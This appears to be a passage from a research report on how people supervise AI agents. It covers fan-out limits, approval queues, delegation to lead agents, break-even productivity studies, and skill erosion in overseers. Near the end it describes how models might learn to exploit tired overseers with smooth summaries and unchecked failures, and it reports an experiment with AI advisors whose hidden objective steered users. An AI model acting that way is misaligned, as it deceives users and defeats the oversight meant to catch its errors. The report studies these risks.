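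Mozannar and colleagues consider multitasking a key way to benefit from agents that perform worse than people. A person can easily start many agents, and even one that finishes only part of its task can leave the person with less to do, depending on where it stops. A full shopping cart is useful, but buying only two of four tickets may be worse than buying none. Mozannar and colleagues see people's ability to oversee all the agents they start as the main limit.

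### Sessions, signals and always-on agents

Magentic-UI runs each task in its own session and lists the sessions in a side panel. An indicator shows whether a session needs the user's input, so the parent can leave the museum booking running and return when the payment needs approval. The indicator helps only with problems the system recognizes, so it won't alert the parent if the agent has picked the wrong Saturday.

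Some tasks consist mostly of waiting, such as watching for Saturday morning tickets to come back on sale. Mozannar and colleagues' platform now includes "Sentinel Steps" for this kind of long-running monitoring. Each step needs a condition to watch for and an interval between checks. Checking every minute for three days means 4,320 checks, nearly all of them useless, but if the agent checks only once a day, someone else will probably get the tickets. The user also has to decide in advance whether the agent should buy the tickets or only send an alert, because they may appear at 3 a.m.

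Some engineers already supervise several coding agents at once. Vorwerck quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four Claude Code sessions open and checks in when necessary. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a service, in public beta since September, that lets developers build agents with durable sessions. An agent can continue its work across several exchanges with the user, and OpenAI handles recovery and compaction. Compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, and a session that lasts for days creates more chances for instructions to be lost this way.

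OpenAI's Dots, announced on September 29, 2026, are agents that keep running after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each Dot runs on a dedicated cloud machine, can browse the web, and can use over 4,000 apps through plugins. A Dot can monitor ongoing work, suggest or complete the next step, and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. It asks for approval before taking sensitive actions.

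An agent like this may never finish its task. A parent who asks one to keep the family's weekends organized will get no final answer to check, so they have to decide when to review its work.

### How many agents one person can handle

Researchers studied a similar problem with robots two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), defined *fan-out* as an estimate of the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes:

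attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

Neglect time is how long the robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person spends on each contact. Fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

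An agent that needs one minute of help after every nine minutes of running takes up a tenth of a person's time, so that person could supervise ten of them.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had people race to search simulated mazes with 18 robots available. With the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 working at once. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 working, and 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. The number depended heavily on the robots and the task, so there is no fixed number of agents that a person can supervise.

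At first, Olsen and Wood measured how long each robot could run before it got stuck, but this overestimated how long people left robots alone. Users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot to solve small problems. Software agents can probably also run longer than a careful user will let them.

### What limits the number as agents run longer

Olsen and Wood divided each contact into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command took little of the time. Giving the answer probably also takes little of the time spent on an approval prompt.

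Results also need checking, and a longer run usually produces more to check. Suppose that each contact takes one minute, regaining context takes another, and verification takes a tenth as long as the agent's work. These numbers are invented. The person could then handle this many agents:

| Agent runs alone for | Contact only | With regaining context | With verification too | Share of attention spent on verification |
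|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 81 minutes | 82 | 41.5 | 9.0 | 80% |
| 7 hours | 421 | 211 | 10.5 | 95% |

In the first row, regaining context takes slightly longer than verification. In the second, verification is the bottleneck. The number of agents can never exceed 11 (1/0.1 + 1), however long they run. If verification took as long as the agent's work, the limit would be two. Regaining context probably also takes longer after a long run, which would lower the limit further.

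The increase from 9 to 81 minutes in this example has the same ratio as a reported one. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. In the example, that increase lets a person supervise only about twice as many agents. Vorwerck's comparison covers all use of Claude Code rather than matched tasks, so some of the difference could come from people giving auto mode longer jobs.

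Before auto mode, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, according to Anthropic findings reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If each turn lasts 45 seconds and each contact with an agent takes the person 30 seconds, one person could handle only 2.5 agents, even without checking any results.

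### Problems that nobody notices

The basic formula assumes that the person responds as soon as an agent needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't realized that it needs help. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with many changes of plan and one with few. Each participant used one of four interfaces, which ranged from a plain table to a system that armed and fired weapons itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

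Including wait times reduced the estimated capacity by 36% for the most automated interface and by up to 67% for the others. With only three people per interface, these differences are uncertain. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all delays in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, far more than queues did.

A clear signal from a waiting agent should remove much of this delay. It doesn't help when an agent is confidently doing the wrong thing, which is often the more serious problem with software agents. The formula also accounts only for time, so a person who keeps ten agents busy could still be approving all their errors.

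In the first trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people ran three tasks at once, and most of the aquarium results were wrong. Because everyone in that study had three tasks and everyone in the drone experiment had four vehicles, neither study can show how many more errors a person misses with each additional agent. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same flawed tasks one at a time and then several at once.

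### Anthropic's staff as managers of agents

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing the same report in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

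The 80% figure may be less of a problem than it sounds. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A coding agent usually does no harm while it waits, unlike a drone, which may be flying over a threat. An employee who lowered the figure by approving requests without reading them would get more output but provide less oversight.

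The report also estimates how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, so the engineers could not keep up even by reading around the clock. They don't need to read every word, since tests can check some of the work and much of the text is probably routine. But they have to choose what to read, and no human checks what they skip unless someone else reads it.

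Employees increasingly use Claude to manage other agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work." It includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that make agents' activity visible. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein reports that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

These are shares of sessions, not working hours, and they come from a company that uses agents far more than most. They also don't show how much of the meta-work catches mistakes. For example, writing instructions for a group of agents counts as meta-work but may involve little checking. The sessions also produce output that somebody may have to review.

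### Queues, batches and priorities

When several agents need a person at once, their requests form a queue, and delays grow quickly as the person gets busier. In a simple queueing model with requests arriving at random, the average wait is the length of a contact multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the person is busy. For two-minute contacts, the average wait is 2 minutes when the person is busy 50% of the time, about 5 minutes at 70% and 18 minutes at 90%. Waits are shorter with only a few agents, because a waiting agent makes no new requests.

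Fan-out is the limit when the person is busy all the time, so a sensible number of agents is well below it. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In a simulation of people supervising robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. In the 81-minute example, staying at 70% of the limit means supervising about six agents instead of nine.

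A queue of requests leaves out the agents that haven't sent one. A parent who clears the queue may feel in control while the museum agent, which sent no request, books the wrong day.

**Batching** reduces the time lost to switching between agents. Suppose three agents each ask four questions, and the parent needs a minute to regain context and half a minute to answer. If the questions arrive one at a time, each from a different agent than the last, they take 18 minutes. If each agent asks its four together, they take 9. But the agents have to wait for the answers or guess in the meantime, and a guess about the entry time may affect everything that follows. Batching can also make it harder to see how the requests depend on one another. If the parent changes the date in the first answer, the price in the fourth question may no longer be right. An "approve all" button would make these dependencies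 even easier to miss and encourage the careless approvals that come with fatigue.

**Ranking requests by risk** shows the person the riskiest ones first, but someone has to judge the risk. Agents seem bad at this. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. Software could instead rank requests by the kind of action, as an action guard does, but a dangerous request that looks routine would still rank low.

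The ranking should also depend on what happens if nobody answers. A payment awaiting approval can usually wait because no money has moved, unless it is for something like tickets that are about to sell out. An alert that an agent is deleting files needs a quick response because the damage continues until someone intervenes. Ranking only by the size of the possible loss could put a large pending payment above a smaller loss that is already happening.

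Tools for managing workload can also take up the attention they are meant to save. One interface in the drone experiment highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the harder session, they had significantly longer queues than participants whose system acted automatically unless they vetoed it.

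A simpler method is to decide in advance which work gets full attention. Zhou uses auto mode for his own code, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks every tool call himself when a session touches production systems. This method doesn't rely on an agent to recognize that its request is important, but the person has to know which work is risky and can run only a limited number of such sessions at once.

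### Putting a lead agent in charge

A person can also delegate some of the supervision to agents. Magentic-UI's orchestrator does this within a task by assigning the steps and judging whether the other agents have completed them. According to Hochstein, Anthropic's employees have gone further by using an agent to sort requests from other agents and having agents review one another's output.

By the fan-out formula, this is a large gain, because the user has to track only one agent. But the user sees only what the lead agent passes on. Suppose the lead agent receives 40 requests in a day, answers 35 itself and sends five to the user. The user may handle those five perfectly and still never learn that the lead agent let another agent delete the wrong files. The end-of-day report may not reveal the mistake, because it is one agent's summary of other agents' reports, and either the reports or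 the summary can omit an error.

Agents that receive delegated work may also mistake the lead agent's instructions for the user's, as in Claude Code. If the parent asked only for a weekend plan, the harness would have to attach that request and any spending limit to each delegated task, and check a train booking against both.

The user could check a random sample of the decisions the lead agent made without asking. Over time, this can give a rough idea of the agent's error rate, but it is a poor way to catch a single serious mistake. If one of the 35 decisions was wrong and the user checks five at random, the chance of finding it is one in seven. It would be better to use the sample to judge whether to trust the lead agent at all, and to have the harness send every payment or permanent deletion to the user, regardless of the lead agent's assessment.

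## Whether human involvement saves more time than it costs

An agent under human oversight improves productivity only if it saves more time than the person spends planning, answering questions, approving actions and checking results.

### The break-even condition

Let *H* be the time a person would need to do the task alone. With an agent, they spend *P* on planning, *I* on interruptions in either direction, and *V* on verification. Let *q* be the chance that a mistake still gets past them, and *R* the time it then takes to put right. Working with the agent pays if:

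*P* + *I* + *V* + *q* × *R* < *H*

Here are two errands, with invented numbers in minutes:

| | Buy museum tickets | Compare aquarium passes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it alone (*H*) | 10 | 12 |
| Planning (*P*) | 2 | 1 |
| Interruptions (*I*) | 1 | 2 |
| Verification (*V*) | 1 | 8 |
| Expected repair (*q* × *R*) | 1% × 120 = 1.2 | 20% × 10 = 2 |
| Total with the agent | 5.2 | 13 |
| Time saved | 4.8 | −1 |

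A missed mistake with the tickets would take two hours to sort out, but the parent still saves time overall because looking over a payment page is quick. Mistakes with the aquarium passes take much less time to fix, but that errand doesn't save time overall because the parent can check the answer only by looking up most of the prices again.

If the parent has to watch the agent work, the agent's running time also counts as the parent's time. People also make mistakes when they work alone, so strictly speaking, *q* should cover only the extra mistakes that come from using the agent.

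Many experiments compare a person working with an agent to the agent working alone. This comparison can show that oversight improves the result, but not that it saves time, because a person who took over and did the entire task by hand would score well.

### Review time in professional work

For office work, OpenAI has estimated most of the terms in the condition. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare models' work with a human expert's. On 220 of the tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version.

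They then estimated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the draft, and redoes the task from scratch if the draft is not good enough. A draft counts as good enough if graders preferred it to the human expert's work:

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Expected time with one try | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87× |
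| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12× |

Asking a model for new drafts until one is good enough saves time only if its success rate is above about 28%, because reviewing a draft takes a little over a quarter of the time that the task does. An expert who did this would work at 0.46 times their normal speed with GPT-4o and 1.39 times with GPT-5.

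These estimates are probably too pessimistic about the models, since a draft can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, they called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If those were the only drafts that needed redoing, the speedup would be roughly 2.2 times. In a reanalysis titled *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) estimates that GPT-5's speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much work a failed draft takes to fix. Even with a perfect model that answered instantly, the speedup could not exceed 3.7 times (404/109) unless review became faster.

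Both analyses assume that reviewers catch every bad draft, but the studies of finished work give good reason to doubt this. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts.

Lijo proposes a way to account for missed errors without knowing how much time each one wastes. Dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an error gives the most time an error can waste, on average, before the tool stops saving time overall.

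His clearest example is an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they knew GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task, or 30%, but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a client could discover and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of work.

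### Magentic-UI with a simulated user

The main quantitative evidence for human involvement in Magentic-UI comes from an experiment with a simulated user. Mozannar and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require browsing, reading files and running code. A second language model played the user, giving feedback on the plan, answering requests for help, and supplying an answer if the agents finished without one.

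The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had notes on each task, including a human-written plan for solving it.

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Tasks in which the agents asked for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Agents and smarter user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Agents and informed user | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

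The informed user raised the success rate by 71% in relative terms, apparently with very little involvement. Mozannar and colleagues take this to suggest that even light feedback can improve results with a fraction of the effort of doing the tasks by hand.

The 10% understates the informed user's involvement. The user supplied the final answer in about 29 of the 162 tasks (18%), where a real person would have had to do at least some of the work. The notes also often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user to guide the agents without revealing it, but answers could still leak in up to 6% of the tasks that the agents finished, or about eight.

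In total, the user may have supplied the answer in up to 37 tasks, while the informed user added only 35 successes. Some of the user's answers were probably wrong, and the agents might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so the supplied answers don't account for the whole gain, but they could account for much of it.

The experiment also counted requests and did not measure time. The 10% leaves out feedback on plans, and a real user would have to read each plan before giving feedback. If a failed task takes the user ten minutes to do by hand, raising the success rate by 21.6 percentage points saves an average of 2.2 minutes per task. Reading and correcting every plan could easily take longer.

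Mozannar and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users also get distracted, reply late and miss things, so they might add less than the simulated ones did. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current agent would solve many more of these tasks alone, leaving a user less to improve.

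### What 12 real users thought

The 12 people in the team's user study spent an hour each with Magentic-UI, which none of them had used before. Their opinions of the main mechanisms were mixed:

| Mechanism | What participants liked | What they disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Co-planning | Adding preferences; four found it easy to express a plan | Five found plans wordy or found several ideas packed into one step |
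| Co-tasking | Correcting errors and making decisions themselves | Two met CAPTCHAs that failed even after they took over |
| Action guards | Two thought that the number of prompts was right | Six found a prompt unnecessary |
| Verification | Four praised the screenshots | Three found the agent's explanations too long |
| Multitasking | Five said that they would want to run tasks in the background | Two found it hard to pick up a task again |

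The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on which about 68 is usually considered average. Nine of the 12 participants found it easy to use, and 11 did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

The most common criticism, from eight participants, was that the system was slow. Four said the slowness would be easier to accept if tasks ran in the background with action guards on. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants may have had little need for help with web tasks, or that the format doesn't suit frequent use. Nine participants expected to use the system mainly to gather information before making the decision themselves.

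This evidence doesn't show whether Magentic-UI saved anyone time. Nobody did the tasks by hand for comparison, and the researchers state that they did not measure productivity, which they say would require long-term controlled trials of people working with and without the system.

### Whether a team beats its better member

A larger study with real users found clear benefits from collaboration, though again only compared with an agent working alone. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people work with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analysis and the literature reviews in research papers. Either side could act or send a message at any time. Users preferred the joint result to an autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews, with 50 sessions for each task.

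The users had helped shape one of the two results and may have favored it for that reason. The study didn't compare either result with what the person could have produced alone in the same time. In the literature reviews, users often had to give step-by-step instructions, and they rated the experience only 3.06 out of 5. They were happiest with data analysis (4.06), where the agent did most of the work and users mainly asked new questions.

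In a version of the study with simulated users and a 30-step limit, collaboration also made agents less likely to finish. The autonomous GPT-4o agent delivered 87.3% of its travel plans, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. The best collaborative version with the same model delivered 73.5%, with an average quality of 0.667. If undelivered plans count as zero, the averages are 0.52 for the autonomous agent and 0.49 for the collaborative one. The collaborative version also has the lower average in data analysis, but not in literature reviews. Real users always got a result because they made sure the work was finished, but their effort counts against any time saved.

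A stricter test compares the human-AI team with both the person and the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that reported all three results. On average, the teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23).

The result depended heavily on which member was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both of them (0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on the two tasks:

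| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. This fits the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, in which people sometimes made a correct plan worse by editing it.

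The finding may not carry over fully to agents. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance, and their average effect was positive (0.22), but there were far too few results to be confident in it. The average was also higher for tasks that involved creating something (0.19) than for choices between fixed options (−0.27), although the 0.19 alone could be due to chance. A parent who sets the date and budget while the agent finds the tickets is dividing the work. Most of these experiments tested something much closer to a second opinion, as when the parent judges whether the agent has found the genuine seller. The analysis also measured performance, not time, so a slightly worse result might still be worthwhile if it was much faster.

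### How much more developers produce

Software development has the best data on time and output because projects keep detailed records, but even the most careful attempt to measure time there had problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asks developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly chooses which ones they may use AI for. In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

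METR recruited 57 developers for a second study, which began that August. Ten of them had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Time had also become hard to measure, since developers worked on other things while an agent ran. Any future test of the break-even condition will have this problem, because it depends on the person's attention, which is harder to record than the time a task takes.

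Other studies count pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers propose adding to a project. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that when Microsoft introduced these agents to tens of thousands of engineers in early 2026, those who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four months of the study.

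A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, became the default (Schulz, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on Cursor's own site). LeadDev reports that this figure comes from comparing 24 organizations with only eight others, and that developers did not reverse significantly more of their changes soon afterward.

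Together, these results make it likely that coding agents increase output, but they are weaker evidence that the agents increase value, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge of their own measure. Some problems may also appear later. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor, which found that they produced code faster in the first two months, while automated warnings and code complexity increased over time.

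Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't describe a comparison group or any adjustment for differences between users, so the figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Developers who switched to auto mode may already have been the heaviest users of agents, or may have had more work suited to agents. They might also have divided their work into smaller pull requests.

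Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the gain would come from removing human involvement, because auto mode replaces most approval prompts. That would support the view that prompts are a time-consuming form of oversight, but it would not show that the remaining involvement saves more time than it takes.

One dataset suggests that human involvement makes agents' code more secure. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, changes that an agent wrote almost entirely introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes people and agents wrote together. This implies that joint changes introduced weaknesses at about 1.2 times the human rate. But people may be less involved in quick experiments where security doesn't matter, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference.

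### Supervised and unsupervised runs compared

Several experiments published in 2026 ran the same tasks with and without a human partner, real or simulated. The broadest, *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 397 tasks, including coding, research proposals and customer service. The agent worked alone in one setting and could ask a partner for information, feedback or permission in another. GPT-4.1 played the partner, so no real person took part.

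Working with a partner raised the agents' average success rate by 8.4 percentage points. The gain was 16.9 points for GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did slightly worse with a partner. Some of the gain came from the test's design, because the customer in the customer service tasks had information the agent needed, so an agent working alone could hardly have succeeded.

The coding and research tasks are a fairer test because the agent had the full request from the start. For these, Wu and colleagues added a third setting, in which the partner volunteered relevant information at a fixed point without waiting for a question:

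| GPT-4.1's success rate | Alone | Partner answers when asked | Partner also volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

When the partner volunteered information instead of only answering questions, this turned 27 failures into successes but 13 successes into failures. Coding accounted for 19 of the gains and six of the losses. The success rates imply eight gains and seven losses in research, so the extra involvement made almost no net difference there.

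*ProSoftArena* (2026) compared two kinds of human involvement in a code editor, using GPT-5 and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL. Having a person watch and take over whenever they saw a problem helped both models. On one level of tasks, it raised Qwen's success rate from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help didn't require a person to watch, but it achieved much less because the agents rarely asked.

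Comparisons of this kind can also overstate how reliable the supervisor is. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist supervised an agent writing scientific software, and none of the physicist's interventions turned out to be wrong or inefficient. The paper attributes this to selection, because the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck. To compare their error rates, someone would have to judge the agent's decisions and the physicist's independently.

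These experiments give little indication of how much supervision would improve the strongest agents of late 2026. The largest used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from the first half of 2025. Supervision also improves results most easily when an agent fails often, and the best agents now fail much less. A new experiment of the same size would need to record the person's time and include a group that worked without an agent.

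### What people contribute when the agent is more skilled

If agents keep improving, there will be more tasks of the kind where Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made the result worse. A user who second-guesses the agent's method on those tasks spends time and may also lose accuracy, although people contribute more than skill.

Tests of Magentic-UI with two simulated users suggest that a person with private knowledge can help an agent without being better at the task. A user smarter than the agents raised the success rate by 12.3 percentage points, while one who was no smarter but had extra information raised it by 21.6. The comparison is imperfect because the informed user's notes described how to solve the task, whereas a real user is more likely to know something such as which child naps in the afternoon.

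GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to an average of 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and what format to use. This was mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. A stronger model might guess more of it, but some facts are known only to the user.

Telling an agent what one prefers can take little time. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), an AI system ran machine-learning experiments for more than 30 days, and people gave it instructions only once every three to five days. Most of these instructions were major changes of direction, such as a switch to another type of model, while the agent handled the daily decisions. However, *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) reports that research agents often had operational problems that needed human "babysitting," which takes time without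 adding any preference or knowledge.

Choosing a research direction takes skill as well as preference. According to *SciΠvot* (2026), human scientists are still needed to diagnose errors and keep experiments focused on the research question.

A parent who approves a payment gives the agent permission to spend the money, and even a better model cannot give itself that permission. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, having a partner raised the share of sensitive tasks without an unauthorized action by an average of 26.9 percentage points, and every model improved. The break-even condition does not count this benefit, because an unauthorized purchase can be what the user would have chosen and take no time to repair.

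Verification is harder to give up than skilled help, even when the agent is very good. Lijo models verification as a search in which each further minute of checking is less likely to turn up a mistake. Suppose that finding a mistake, when there is one, takes an average of five minutes, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Well above that level, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, so an improvement from 50% to 5% saves about as much time as one from 10% to 1%.

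If the error rate is below 0.85%, the person should stop checking, but they first need good evidence that it is that low. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence would take 352 checked drafts of the same kind without a mistake. A company that processes invoices could collect that many in a few weeks. A family that visits a museum once a month would need 29 years, so the parent has to keep glancing at the payment page or rely on evidence from other people's bookings.

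## What overseeing agents does to the people who do it

The break-even condition includes the time a person spends on a task but not how the work affects them. A developer who lets agents write code for a year might save time on every task but become worse at judging code. A small amount of human involvement would then become less protective the longer people relied on it.

### The irony of automation

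In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the process by hand lose their skill at it, and if they haven't been following it closely, they don't know its state when an alarm sounds. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

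Better automation can make overseers worse at catching mistakes without being more dangerous overall. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its overseer catches half of them, so 50 get through. If a better agent makes 10 and the overseer, now out of practice, catches none, only 10 get through. The overseer's decline matters more if the remaining mistakes are the worst ones, or if people give the agent riskier work because they believe someone is checking it.

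### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to LLM agents. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reliable oversight takes skill at the task and situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and understanding the circumstances.
2. Extended use of agents erodes both.
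3. Current agent designs add to the erosion.
4. Careless approvals may feed back into training and make agents harder to oversee.

There is fairly direct evidence that oversight takes skill. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to finish less of it, because they broke the task down and scrutinized the agent's output. Anthropic found that Claude Code users who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. This knowledge mattered more than coding skill. In the earlier experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed over three times as large a share of the defects as beginners did.

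There is much less direct evidence that using agents erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. After clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of it. The AI was also a detection aid, not an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because people who hand over part of a task would presumably show less brain activity while doing it.

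Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Some engineers who used agents heavily worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. None of these studies tested directly for skill loss. A direct test would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after months of using agents, and compare the change with that in people who kept working by hand.

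The evidence on situation awareness is older but more directly relevant. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with the help of an automated system. Those with full automation were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide when the system failed. Similarly, a developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said that a change as small as a font size took "quite a bit of time" because the developer had not written the code.

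Mitchell and colleagues object that under current designs, agents produce long streams of reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and one person has to pursue a goal and act as safety inspector at the same time. The best evidence that this wears people down is approval fatigue within a single session. But removing the approval prompts, as auto mode does, could also count as pushing people out of the loop, because users then get less practice and know less about what the agent is doing. Researchers would have to measure people's skill and awareness under each design to show which is worse for the overseer.

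The feedback loop is the most speculative part of the argument, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If training counts that approval as a success, the model may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. It could also learn which failures users tend not to check for.

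An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), gives this some indirect support. In the experiment, 233 people consulted AI advisors about everyday financial and emotional decisions. Two of the three advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, but 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful. The ratings carried some information, since 97.5% called the neutral advisor helpful on financial decisions. But a developer who trained on them would mostly reward bad advice.

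Developers can also score agents with tests or other models, which would weaken the loop. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the shift toward AI feedback but see it as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting these systems.

### Whether people, tools or better agents will solve the problem

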